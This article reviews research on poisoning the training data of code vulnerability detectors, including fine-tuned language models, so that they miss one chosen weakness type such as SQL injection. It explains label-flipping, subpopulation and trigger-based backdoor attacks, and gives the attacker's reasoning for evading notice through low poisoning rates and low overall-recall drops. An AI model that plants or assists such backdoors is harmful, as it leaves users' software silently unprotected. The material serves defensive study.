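# Data poisoning that makes vulnerability detectors miss chosen weakness types

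## How vulnerability detectors are trained and where an attacker can reach them

A vulnerability detector is a model that reads source code and labels it as vulnerable or not, sometimes adding the type of weakness. It learns to do this from thousands of labeled functions. Data poisoning means adding or altering some of these examples so that the trained model makes the errors an attacker wants. Here, the attacker wants the detector to miss vulnerabilities. Users would soon notice if it missed all of them, but a detector that misses only one type of weakness could stay in use for a long time.

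### One flaw and its fix

SQL injection is a convenient example because the flaw and its fix fit in a few lines. Programs use SQL, a language, to send commands to a database, and the flaw arises when a program builds a command by pasting in text that a user typed. The function below, modelled on an example in MITRE's *CWE-89* entry, looks up a customer's orders.

```python
def find_orders(db, customer, item):
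    query = ("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + customer
             + "' AND item = '" + item + "'")
    return db.execute(query)
```

With ordinary input this works. But a quotation mark in `item` ends the quoted text early, and the database then reads whatever follows as part of the command. A user can add a condition that is always true and receive every customer's orders. The fix keeps command and data apart:

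```python
def find_orders(db, customer, item):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND item = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (customer, item))
```

The question marks are placeholders. The database receives the values separately and never treats them as commands.

A detector should flag the vulnerable version of a function and pass the patched one. This is hard partly because the two versions share most of their text. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a small language model told vulnerable functions from their own patched versions. The model scored an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

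### The CWE catalogue and the yes-or-no output

The number 89 comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. A separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), records individual flaws in particular products, and the CWE number on a CVE record identifies the type of weakness. Version 5.0 of the CWE list, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). SQL injection (CWE-89) ranked second in the 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, which MITRE compiled from the weaknesses behind 39,080 CVE records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

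Weakness types nest inside one another. CWE-89 belongs to a broader class of flaws in data queries (CWE-943), and in a simplified view of the catalogue it sits directly under injection (CWE-74). It also has a narrower variant for Hibernate, a Java database library. Types can overlap too. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* that cross-site scripting and server-side template injection both count as CWE-74, and they consider CWE numbers unreliable as a single correct answer. What counts as one weakness type is therefore partly a choice, and an attacker and a defender may choose differently.

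Many detectors never output a CWE number at all. Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, give the usual formulation. Each function *c* has a label *y*, which is 1 for vulnerable and 0 otherwise, and training looks for the model *f* that minimises

Σ L(f(cᵢ), yᵢ) + λω(f)

where L penalises wrong predictions and the second term discourages needlessly complicated models. The type of weakness appears nowhere in this expression. The trained model produces one score per function, and the user picks one threshold above which a function counts as vulnerable. Lowering the threshold catches more of every type and raises more false alarms. There is no separate setting for SQL injection.

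Code that builds database queries looks different from code that copies memory, so a model can be good at finding weaknesses in one and bad at finding them in the other without anyone intending it. Because the detector has no setting for each weakness type, an attacker who wants it to miss SQL injection has to create that blind spot through the training examples, and a defender can find it only by testing the detector on SQL injection specifically.

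### Three designs

The simplest design computes a small set of measurements for each function and gives them to a standard classification algorithm. Zhou and colleagues built one for comparison, using 4 measures of complexity, 11 of vulnerability-prone constructs, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. It reached 61.4% accuracy on their combined data, compared with 72.3% for their own model, a neural network that processes each function as a graph of its syntax, control flow and data flow. *On the resilience of traditional AI algorithms towards poisoning attacks* studies the simpler design in C#, C/C++ and PHP because it is fast, as triage requires. With only 15 numbers per function, though, such a classifier may be unable to tell SQL injection from other flaws, in which case an attacker would struggle to hide one without hiding others.

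A fine-tuned code model learns its own features from training data. CodeBERT, the most familiar example, is a neural network that its developers first trained on a large body of code and accompanying text. To turn it into a detector, a team adds a small classification layer and continues training on labelled functions. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists Devign and Big-Vul among the datasets for this step. Because the model's input is the code itself, it can learn to rely on any pattern that recurs in the examples, including an odd variable name unrelated to security.

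The third design uses a general large language model. A user can prompt it with a function and a question, which requires no vulnerability dataset of the user's own, or fine-tune it on labelled examples, as with CodeBERT. De Wachter and colleagues prompted Intern-Decision-4B, a model with 4.5 billion parameters that returns a score for each permitted answer and writes no text. It separated vulnerable from benign functions with an AUC of 0.73, too weak to decide anything alone, so they used it to order a queue of suspicious functions that other software had picked out. Coding agents and human reviewers then checked candidates from the queue. The campaign searched more than 4,000 C and C++ projects and confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws. Such a system misses a vulnerable function when it ranks the function so far down the queue that nobody reads it.

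All three designs are in use in 2026, though attention has moved toward the third. Nong and colleagues coded 111 papers on vulnerability data in detail. Of the 67 papers from 2025–26, 37 involve prompting and 11 involve deep learning, which they count separately from fine-tuning. Of the 17 from before 2023, 10 involve deep learning. They chose the papers by hand, so the counts suggest a trend but don't measure each design's share of the field, and papers are a poor guide to what companies run. De Wachter and colleagues describe an OpenAI run in which one of the company's strongest models validated and patched 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, at about $1,280 each. That cost is one reason cheaper designs are still in use. De Wachter and colleagues also cite a classifier on classic code metrics that matched leading language models, and a new evaluation of CodeBERT-family models.

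### The path of a training example

Suppose the unsafe `find_orders` sits in a public project. Someone reports the flaw, the report becomes a CVE record, and a maintainer fixes the flaw in a commit, which is a recorded set of changes with a short message. Dataset builders then look for that commit. *MegaVul* (2024) started from the CVE database and followed the references in each record to code on 28 hosting sites. For *DiverseVul* (2023), Chen, Ding and colleagues crawled websites that list security issues. Zhou and colleagues filtered commit messages for words such as "injection".

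The commit usually supplies the label too. A script takes the functions that the fix changed and marks their earlier versions as vulnerable, so nobody has to read them. The CWE number, where a dataset has one, commonly comes from the CVE record. If the maintainer also tidied an unrelated logging function in the same commit, the script may label that function vulnerable. Such errors are common even without an attacker. The method is useful because it produces large datasets. Chen and colleagues obtained 18,945 vulnerable functions of 150 CWE types, and 330,492 non-vulnerable ones, from 7,514 commits.

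Devign, the dataset used in most backdoor studies of detectors, took more labour to build. (Zhou and colleagues gave the name to their neural network, but later work mostly uses it for the data.) Zhou's team collected commits from four large C projects: the Linux kernel, the emulator QEMU, the network analyser Wireshark and the media library FFmpeg. Four security researchers spent about 600 hours sorting the filtered commits into those that fixed a vulnerability and those that did not, working in two rounds with cross-checking. Each function took the label of its commit. The team removed functions that its tools could not process, leaving 27,652 vulnerable and 31,313 non-vulnerable functions, and released part of this set.

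Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "code_x_glue_cc_defect_detection"* describes the version of Devign that most people download, which has 21,854 functions for training and 2,732 each for validation and testing. Each entry has an identifier, the source code, a 0-or-1 label, the project and the commit, but no CWE type. An experiment on the unmodified dataset can therefore show that a detector misses vulnerable code, but not which types of weakness it misses. Researchers would have to add the types first, and even then the dataset is unlikely to contain much SQL injection, because its C code comes from emulator and video software.

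A poisoned sample in a public dataset can spread to later datasets built from it. *Data and Context Matter* presents VulGate, which merges ten earlier collections, including Devign, Big-Vul, DiverseVul and MegaVul, into 236,663 functions covering 180 CWE types. The samples were cleaned, which may remove a poisoned one, but any that remain can reach people who never used the original dataset.

Finally, a team fine-tunes a model and may publish it. Other teams reuse published models much as they reuse datasets. For example, InternLM made Intern-Decision-4B by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, and De Wachter and colleagues then used Intern-Decision-4B off the shelf. Someone who downloads a model gets its parameters but cannot tell from them which examples it was trained on.

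An outsider's opportunities differ from stage to stage:

| Stage | What an outsider could alter |
|---|---|
| Public repository | The code, by publishing a project or proposing a change to someone else's |
| Security fix | The code, and indirectly the label, since contributors decide what a commit contains and how its message describes it |
| Automatic label | The label, but only through the commits and reports that the script reads |
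| Shared dataset | Code and label together, by contributing samples or circulating an altered copy |
| Fine-tuning | Normally nothing; an insider or a contractor could alter everything |
| Published model | The finished model, by uploading one with a hidden fault |

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes an outsider who leaves corrupted data on the web for a crawler to collect from one who can send samples straight to whoever assembles the dataset. This difference matters a great deal for detectors, which need a label for each function as well as the code. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has no access to the victim's private data or training system, and who instead publishes repositories, proposes changes to popular projects,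 posts snippets on forums and inflates a project's apparent popularity. That is a natural assumption for a model that learns to write code from raw code, but none of those four activities directly sets a detector's labels. The attacker would have to mislead the labelling script or get hold of the dataset at a later stage. Experiments that change labels in a downloaded copy of Devign skip this step, so they measure how a poisoned dataset affects a detector, but not how easily an outsider could poison it.

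Once a wrong label is in the training data, few checks would catch it. The most convincing check is an exploit that runs. Nong and colleagues examined 24 datasets built around such executable evidence and found that researchers used none of them for training. Detectors learn instead from collections of code samples, where this evidence is much rarer.

### What the attacker wants, and how to measure it

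The first possible aim is to make the detector miss all code with one type of weakness. For example, every SQL injection vulnerability would then pass, including those that programmers write by accident, and the attacker would not need to change the code being inspected. Researchers call this a subpopulation attack, which is poisoning that raises the error on one natural group of inputs. The simplest method is label flipping, which marks vulnerable training examples as safe without changing their code. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes label flipping from attacks that alter only the input and keep its correct label, and from attacks that alter both.

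The relevant measure is recall for each CWE type, the share of vulnerable samples of that type that the detector flags. Overall recall is an average of these figures, weighted by how common each type is, so it can hide a large drop on a rare type. If SQL injection makes up 2% of the vulnerable test samples and recall on it falls from 80% to zero, overall recall drops by 1.6 percentage points, which could easily pass for ordinary variation between training runs.

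The other aim is to plant a backdoor, so that the detector behaves normally until code contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then reports that code as safe. This suits an attacker who will later submit their own code for inspection, because the backdoor hides a flaw only in code that contains the trigger. *TrojanedCM* (2023), which provides deliberately poisoned code models for research, took vulnerable Devign functions, added a statement with no effect or renamed a variable, and changed the label to non-defective. Ye and colleagues also attack defect detection, using rare equivalents of common ways of writing code as triggers. Both studies treat all vulnerable code as a single class, so neither tested whether an attack can target one weakness type.

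Ye and colleagues state the attacker's aim as two conditions. The poisoned model's expected error on clean inputs should be about the same as that of a model trained on clean data, and the probability that it gives the attacker's chosen answer on inputs with the trigger should exceed a high threshold, such as 0.9. Experimenters check the first condition with clean accuracy, which is accuracy on test data without triggers, and the second with the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. The attack success rate needs a baseline because a detector with 70% recall already misses 30% of vulnerable functions even without a trigger, so a rate of 30% on vulnerable functions might not reflect any effect of the attack.

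Both kinds of study also report a poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls. A 5% rate on the public Devign training set is about 1,090 functions. The rate can be misleading for an attack on one weakness type, because it is a share of the whole dataset. DiverseVul has nearly 350,000 functions, but an average of only about 126 vulnerable functions per CWE type. An attacker who controlled every example of an average type would have a poisoning rate below 0.04%.

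Both aims differ from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training alone and disguises code so that an unaltered model passes it. Evasion and a backdoor can look identical from outside, because in both cases the detector receives vulnerable code with a harmless-looking change and reports it as safe. Running the same changed code through a detector trained on clean data can tell them apart. If that detector also misses the vulnerability, the change itself disguised the code, and the poisoning did not cause the miss.

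## Theory: how a few wrong labels can hide one type of weakness

Most poisoning research studies attacks that either lower a model's accuracy on all inputs or make it misclassify a few inputs chosen in advance. Hiding SQL injection falls between these two, because the attacker wants errors on a whole category of code, including functions not yet written. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) formally defined this intermediate goal in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* and tested attacks without triggers on photographs, census records and film reviews, but not on code.

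### The formal goal

The attacker begins with a filter function F, a rule that returns 1 for inputs in the chosen group and 0 for all others. Two quantities then measure the attack:

target damage = (error of the poisoned model) − (error of the clean model), where F(x) = 1

collateral damage = (error of the poisoned model) − (error of the clean model), where F(x) = 0

A successful attack has high target damage and collateral damage near zero. Both are measured on test data that the attacker never had, so an attack that only affects particular known examples does not count. If the target group is code vulnerable to SQL injection (CWE-89), target damage is the drop in recall on that code. Collateral damage covers missed flaws of other types and new false alarms.

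Jagielski and colleagues assume a fairly weak attacker, who can add training examples but cannot remove or change existing ones. The attacker does not know the model's parameters or the exact training data, but has a separate sample of similar data. For vulnerability detectors, the public datasets would provide such a sample.

With FeatureMatch, the attacker chooses the group by known attributes. In a vulnerability dataset, this could mean every sample labeled CWE-89 (SQL injection). ClusterMatch instead uses a model's internal representation, the list of numbers a neural network computes from each input before it gives an answer. The attacker trains a substitute model, groups inputs whose numbers are close together, and targets one of these clusters. A cluster need not match any CWE type, and might contain most SQL injection samples along with some other code that builds commands from text.

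To poison a group with m training examples, the attacker adds αm mislabelled ones, where α is usually between 0.5 and 2. For an average CWE type in DiverseVul, even α = 2 means only about 250 wrong labels, or 0.07% of the dataset. An attacker who can change existing labels needs fewer. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama et al., 2024) studies this variant, in which α = 1 means flipping half of the group's labels and α = 2 means flipping two thirds.

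Poisoning usually works better against clusters than against groups defined by attributes. On face photographs at α = 2, the worst-hit cluster lost 56 percentage points of accuracy, while the worst-hit group defined by age and race lost 40. Attacks also worked better on clusters taken from a later layer of the network, closer to its output. CWE types are more like attributes because people defined them, so an attacker who wants to hide exactly CWE-89 depends on the detector having learned to represent SQL injection distinctly.

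### How wrong labels move the decision boundary

The decision boundary separates the inputs that a model calls vulnerable from those that it calls safe. For an ordinary neural network, nobody can calculate by hand how one label moves it. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, describe a special case in which the calculation is simple. For extremely wide networks with strong regularisation, which limits the influence of any single example, the prediction for a new input t is the sign of

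Σ yᵢ Q(t, i)

Here yᵢ is +1 if training example i is labeled "vulnerable" and −1 if it is labeled "safe", and Q(t, i) measures how similarly the network treats t and i. The prediction is thus a sum of all training labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to t.

Suppose t is a new function with an SQL injection flaw, and the training data contains the four groups below. The numbers are invented, and all other code is too different from t to matter.

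| Training examples | Label | Similarity to t | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 SQL injection flaws | vulnerable | 0.9 | +9 |
| 10 patched versions of them | safe | 0.6 | −6 |
| 10 command injection flaws | vulnerable | 0.4 | +4 |
| 10 patched versions of them | safe | 0.3 | −3 |

The total is +4, so the detector flags t. Suppose the attacker labels one of the SQL injection flaws as safe. Its contribution changes from +0.9 to −0.9, which lowers the total by 1.8, to +2.2. A second wrong label lowers the total to +0.4, and a third to −1.4. The detector now passes t and will pass other functions with similar totals, because the boundary has moved across the region of code where SQL injection flaws lie.

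Three wrong labels out of ten were enough because the patched functions had already moved the total toward "safe". Vulnerability datasets contain many pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, so a type of weakness may be easier to hide if its vulnerable code closely resembles the patched code.

The same sum shows how poisoning one weakness type can spill over to another. Command injection is a related flaw in which user input ends up in an operating-system command, and a new example of it would, by symmetry, also start at +4. Each of the three wrong labels on SQL injection lowers its total by 0.8, so it ends at +1.6 and the detector still flags it. But suppose the network represents the two types as more alike, with a similarity of 0.7 between their flaws and 0.6 between one type's flaws and the other type's patched code. The starting totals are still +4, and three wrong labels still hide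 SQL injection. Each wrong label now lowers the command injection example's total by 1.4, which takes it to −0.2 after all three, so the detector misses it too, even though the attacker changed no command injection labels.

Spill-over to memory errors should be much weaker. *From Generalist to Specialist* (Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2024) contrasts SQL injection with out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), where a program reads past the end of a block of memory. Code for the two has little in common. But even specialists can find closely related types hard to tell apart. The paper's example of an out-of-bounds read copies text into a buffer that may be too small, which is an out-of-bounds write.

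In the special case above, the optimal attack on a single test input flips labels in order of their contribution, largest first, until the total changes sign. A whole type of weakness has many test inputs, each with its own ranking of influential examples, and the proof does not extend to choosing flips for all of them together.

Choosing the most harmful flips is much harder for models in general, because testing each set of flips means training a new model. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, call the problem intractable. Even with their 100 training examples, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 to flip. Their shortcut chooses one flip at a time, keeping whichever does the most harm, which takes about 1,800 training runs. Twenty flips multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 to 6.0 on three datasets. That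 attack aimed to increase errors overall rather than on one group. Jagielski and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by sampling examples from the group and giving them a wrong label, so their results may understate what an attacker who chose examples more carefully could do.

Researchers can also calculate how many flips are certain to leave a prediction unchanged, which is two in the invented example. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) gave the first exact method for neural networks, but it worked only on small datasets. Mohgaonkar and colleagues made the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, where some predictions provably stay the same despite 1,000 wrong labels. Such guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also probably offer little protection for rare types of weakness, since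 fewer wrong labels are needed to change a prediction that rests on a few dozen similar examples.

### Why overall recall hardly moves

Suppose a test set has 1,000 vulnerable samples, 40 of them SQL injection, and a detector has 80% recall on every weakness type. It finds 800 of the samples, including 32 of the 40 with SQL injection. If an attack cuts recall on SQL injection to 10% and leaves the other types unchanged, the detector finds only 4 of the 40. It loses 28 detections, so overall recall falls from 80% to 77.2%.

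Overall recall is a weighted average, so it drops by 0.04 × 70 = 2.8 percentage points. Accuracy drops less because it also counts safe code. With 9,000 safe functions in the test set, 28 extra misses lower accuracy by 0.28 points. The loss may be even smaller, because the wrong "safe" labels also push the detector toward correctly labeling patched query functions "safe", which may reduce false alarms.

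Spill-over makes the attack easier to notice. If recall also falls by 10 points on 200 samples of related types, the detector misses another 20 samples and overall recall drops to 75.2%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to prefer a type that is unlike the others.

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) states the same limit for accuracy: misclassifying every example of a class that makes up a fraction β of the data cannot lower overall accuracy by more than β. Dahme trained a network to recognise vehicles by sound and relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars. These were 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the trucks in the training data. The poisoned model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

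It is a little odd that accuracy did not change at all. Trucks were 2.7% of the recordings, so missing nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by over 2 points. Either the clean model already missed many trucks, or the poisoned one improved on other vehicles. Cars made up 84% of the data, so overall accuracy was already a poor guide to performance on trucks. A rare class has little effect on overall accuracy in any dataset, but the size of the effect on trucks comes from this experiment alone, and Dahme tested only one small network with three random seeds.

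### When no algorithm can undo the damage

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners cannot defend themselves. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The data falls into k groups that do not overlap, and the learner knows which group each input belongs to.
- The learner gives one answer, 0 or 1, for each whole group.
- That answer depends only on the training labels within the group. Jagielski and colleagues call such a learner locally dependent.
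- The learner picks the answer with the fewest errors on its training data, which means the majority label.

Under these assumptions, for any dataset of n examples, an attacker can add at most n/k examples so that the learner keeps its original answers with probability below one half.

The proof uses the fact that the smallest of k groups in a dataset of n examples has at most n/k examples. The attacker adds a copy of each of them with the opposite label. The group then has equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, and a learner cannot tell from the data which are correct. One more wrong label puts the wrong labels in the majority. In a dataset of 1,000 examples and five groups, the smallest of which makes up 1% of the population, 20 added examples are enough with a probability above 99%. Gupta and colleagues prove a similar result for flipped labels that covers every group, not just the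 smallest.

Neural code models only partly satisfy these assumptions. CWE types overlap and nest, and one function can contain two flaws. More seriously, a detector must not give the same answer for all code that builds database queries, because some of that code is vulnerable and some is safe. The theorem still applies if the model represents vulnerable and patched queries as two separate groups. If the model cannot tell them apart, the detector could barely find SQL injection before the attack, so the attacker has little to destroy. De Wachter and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.56 on such pairs, which suggests that this can happen, at least with a small language model.

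Local dependence holds, for example, for nearest-neighbour classifiers and certain shallow, wide neural networks, and there is indirect evidence that it holds for larger networks. But a network uses the same parameters for all its inputs, so labels in one group can affect predictions in another. Such spill-over violates the assumption. Gupta and colleagues define a looser version, in which predictions within a group need only be similar, but they prove their theorem only for the strict version.

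The film-review experiment by Jagielski and colleagues is a rough test of the theorem. They trained BERT, the language model whose architecture CodeBERT adapts, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. At α = 2, a group has two wrong labels for each right one, so a learner that fits the theorem would get the entire group wrong. The worst-hit group lost 51 points of accuracy, and the five worst-hit groups lost 30 on average. At α = 1, where the theorem predicts a tie, these losses were 20 and 13 points. No group in any of their experiments fell to zero accuracy at α = 2. BERT therefore partly fits the theorem, and CodeBERT may too, though none of these works measures local dependence in a code model.

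Large pre-trained code models can be robust to scattered wrong labels, but this may not protect them from an attack on one CWE type. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put wrong labels into a dataset of Java programs classified by the problem they solve. The errors harmed small models trained from scratch, while large pre-trained models were highly robust. But the errors were spread over all 250 classes. Most labels near any given program were therefore still correct, and a model that follows the local majority still gets the right answer. An attack on one CWE type puts all its wrong labels in the same place, where they can form the local majority. Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning to keep one kind of noise, which moves programs from each class into one particular other class, below 50%, because above that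 the model would take the wrong class for the true one. They did not add artificial errors to vulnerability data.

This attack does not affect a general language model used only through prompting, because the model has learned nothing from a labelled vulnerability dataset. The theorem also covers only defences that work from the poisoned data alone. Jagielski and colleagues note that a carefully annotated validation set could reveal the attack if the defender knows which groups to check. For a vulnerability detector, that set would need trustworthy examples of the targeted weakness, such as SQL injection. It is therefore fair to call the attack impossible to defend against through automatic repair under strict assumptions, but a security team that can collect its own test cases may be able to detect it.

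### Which groups and models are most exposed

Poisoning tends to do more damage to larger models. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, internet comments and celebrity photographs. Human annotations defined the groups, and the attacks used no triggers. At α = 2, average target damage was 89% higher in the largest model than in the smallest for census records, 45% higher for comments and 22% for photographs. A demonstration on artificial data shows why. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, so correctly labelled points nearby hold it in place. A network with two layers of 300 units can bend its boundary around the poisoned group without affecting the rest of the data.

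The damage also depends on how much of the model developers train. When Jagielski and colleagues trained only BERT's last block and classifier, the worst-hit group lost 20 points at α = 2, compared with 51 when they trained every layer. Teams often fine-tune all of CodeBERT, which would make their detectors more exposed. However, the largest text model Gupta and colleagues used was DistilBERT, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and extending the trend to models thousands of times larger would be speculative.

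The effect of a group's size is less clear. In the comments, Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on the smallest groups did almost nothing, with average damage of about 4%, while attacks on large groups did heavy damage whatever the model. Model size mattered most for groups of intermediate size. For one group of 314 harmless comments mentioning Buddhism, the attack lowered accuracy by 2 points in the smallest BERT and by 82 in a medium-sized one. By this measure, an average CWE type in DiverseVul might be too small to attack, since it has only 126 vulnerable functions and DiverseVul is larger than the comment dataset.

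Other results contradict any simple threshold for group size. Jagielski and colleagues severely reduced models' accuracy on clusters of about 130 film reviews and on one cluster of only 29 faces. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) reports attacks on thousands of groups in artificial data and census records. It found no strong correlation between a group's size and the difficulty of attacking it, measured as the amount of poison needed to make the model misclassify half of the group. Two groups of female clerical workers, similar in size and both classified perfectly beforehand, differed only in recorded relationship status, yet one needed poison equal to 7% of the clean data and the other 2%.

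Difficulty did correlate with how much worse a model had to perform on other data to get the group wrong. Rose and colleagues looked for the model that fit the clean data best while misclassifying at least half of the group, and compared its loss with that of the clean model. If the difference was small, the attack was easy, because little of the clean data counteracted the change. This is the collateral damage problem from the attacker's side. Groups were also easier to attack when many similar points already had the opposite label, as patched functions do in the example above, although difficulty still varied widely among groups with similar shares of such points. When the classes were already hard to separate, nearly every group was easy to attack. These results all come from linear classifiers, so they may not carry over to neural networks.

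Gupta and colleagues also conjecture that a group is easier to attack when the features defining it are explicit in the input. Census records state a person's education, while a model has to infer age from a photograph, and the damage was higher in the census data. SQL injection seems to be an explicit type, because the code usually contains query text and database calls. A missing permission check is harder to recognise, because the model has to detect that something is absent. By this reasoning, SQL injection should be among the easier types to hide. However, many datasets contain few examples of it, which suggests it would be harder to hide. The theory does not determine which effect is stronger, so settling the question requires experiments on individual CWE types.

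### What changes when the attacker uses a trigger

In a backdoor attack, target damage is measured on inputs with a trigger added, and collateral damage is measured on all natural data, including the natural SQL injection that a subpopulation attack would target. The attacker must therefore be able to add the trigger to the code that the detector will inspect, which a subpopulation attack does not require.

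In return, a trigger gives the poisoned examples a shared odd pattern that sets them apart, so there are almost no similar clean examples to counteract their wrong labels. A trigger also leaves per-type recall on natural code intact, so testing the detector on genuine SQL injection samples will not reveal a well-made backdoor.

The distinction can disappear for rare types. Dahme also ran the truck experiment with a trigger, a small bright square stamped on the image of each poisoned recording's sound. The model misclassified 94.87% of trucks both with and without the square. Mislabelling about a quarter of the truck examples had already made the model miss nearly all trucks, so the trigger had no further effect. A backdoor for a rare CWE type could fail in the same way if the attacker builds it from that type's few training examples. The detector would then miss other people's flaws of that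 type as well as the attacker's, and a test of per-type recall would expose the attack.

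## Experiments that target one chosen category

A direct test would be to mislabel the examples of one CWE type in a detector's training data, then measure recall on that type and on all the others. No study published by December 2026 appears to have done this with a modern code model, although datasets such as DiverseVul record the CWE types it would require. The closest evidence comes from a study that examined individual CWE types using simple classifiers, and from attacks that hid one user's security alerts, one family of malware or one class of photographs.

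### Weakness types in simple classifiers

In *On the Resilience of Traditional AI Algorithms Toward Poisoning Attacks*, González-Manzano and Garcia-Alfaro (2025) poisoned detectors for C#, C/C++ and PHP that rely on simple code measurements. They tested label flipping, function renaming and the insertion of dead code, which has no effect on what the program does. Overall detection suffered mainly when more than 20% of the data was false, but detection of some of the most frequent CWE types changed at lower percentages.

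The study's abstract doesn't name those types, give the lower rates, or say whether the poisoning targeted particular types. Its wording is consistent with poisoning the data as a whole and measuring each type afterwards, which is the safer reading. If so, the result is evidence that some types are easier to disturb than others, but not that an attacker can choose which one to hide. "Changed" is also vague, because poisoning can cause false alarms as well as missed flaws.

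Most outsiders could not come close to poisoning 20% of a training set. In one the size of Devign's public training set, they would have to poison about 4,370 functions.

The most resilient algorithms were k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines in C# and C/C++, and a small neural network in PHP. The result for k-nearest neighbours makes sense for scattered errors, because the algorithm labels a new function by a majority vote of the most similar training examples. Suppose it uses five examples, all of them truly vulnerable, and an attacker has flipped labels at random. If 20% of labels are wrong, the vote is wrong about 6% of the time, rising to 32% if 40% of labels are wrong.

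The same vote gives little protection when the wrong labels are concentrated in one weakness type. If an attacker flips 60% of the labels on that type, votes among its examples go wrong 68% of the time. If the type makes up 2% of the data, the overall poisoning rate is only 1.2%. An algorithm that copes well with general poisoning could therefore be among the most exposed to an attack on one type. This is a theoretical prediction, and it would be easy to test.

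The other two attacks probably depend heavily on the detector's design. Adding dead code changes measurements such as length or complexity. Renaming a function has no effect on a classifier whose measurements don't include names, but it could strongly affect CodeBERT, which takes the code itself as input. Results for these attacks on simple classifiers may therefore not apply to code models.

### One user's security alerts

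Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tried to make a modern language model dismiss one category of input, every security alert from a user called Alice. The model sorts alerts rather than code. In their scenario, a security team replaces its model with a fine-tuned version that scores better on a benchmark, without knowing that someone has trained it to dismiss Alice's alerts.

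The alerts are synthetic, and each has a user name, a short text about a suspicious process, and a label. The clean dataset contains 850 benign alerts and 150 malicious ones. Karlsen and Eilertsen then wrote 200 malicious alerts from Alice and labelled them all benign. They added half of these to the clean data and kept the other half for testing. The attacker therefore supplied about 9% of the 1,100 alerts in the poisoned dataset, and 40% of its truly malicious alerts had the wrong label. The attack is closer to a subpopulation attack than to a backdoor, which is what Karlsen and Eilertsen call it, because Alice's name is an ordinary part of her alerts and nobody has to insert it.

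They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, with 8 and 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the validation set | Alice's malicious alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

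Judging by the figures, the poisoned models seem to have called every alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen instead conclude that the models perform well in general but have a complete blind spot for Alice.

The two poisoned models may have learned to call every alert benign. Both scored exactly 82.7%, although their clean versions were 10 points apart. The untrained Qwen model flagged all of Alice's malicious alerts and scored 17.3%, which is about what a model would score by calling everything malicious, since 15% of the clean dataset is malicious. If it did call everything malicious, a model that called everything benign would score 82.7% on the same test set. Always answering "benign" would also be easy to learn from the poisoned dataset, where 86% of the labels were "benign".

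This is an inference from the published figures, and the match could be a coincidence. Recall on malicious alerts from other users would settle the question, but Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report it. If the inference is right, the attack made the model stop escalating any alerts, not just those from one user, and a team would presumably notice.

The clean Qwen model is a poor baseline. Its 86% accuracy is only 3.3 points higher than it would get by labeling every alert benign. If 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious and the model raised no false alarms, it caught only about a fifth of the malicious ones. The clean model also missed 71% of Alice's alerts, which therefore looks like a general weakness, and poisoning can raise that miss rate by at most 29 points.

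Llama is the better test, because its miss rate on Alice's alerts rose from 20% to 100%. But its general accuracy also fell by 13 points, which should not happen if the attack affects only her alerts. The experiment shows that 100 wrong labels can badly damage a small fine-tuned classifier, but it is weak evidence that the damage can be limited to one user.

### One family of malware

Malware detection is the closest well-tested analogue. Malware comes in many families, which are groups of programs with similar code or behaviour, often by the same author. The classifier only labels a program as malicious or benign, without identifying its family, and an attacker may care about only one family. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observed that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware, so they designed a backdoor that works for only one family.

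The attacker adds a trigger to harmless apps and submits them with their correct label, "benign", so the classifier learns to associate the trigger with benign apps. An ordinary trigger of this kind would help any malware carrying it evade detection. Yang and colleagues instead search for a trigger that makes only the target malware family look benign. They choose it to change the classifier's decision only in combination with features that members of the family share.

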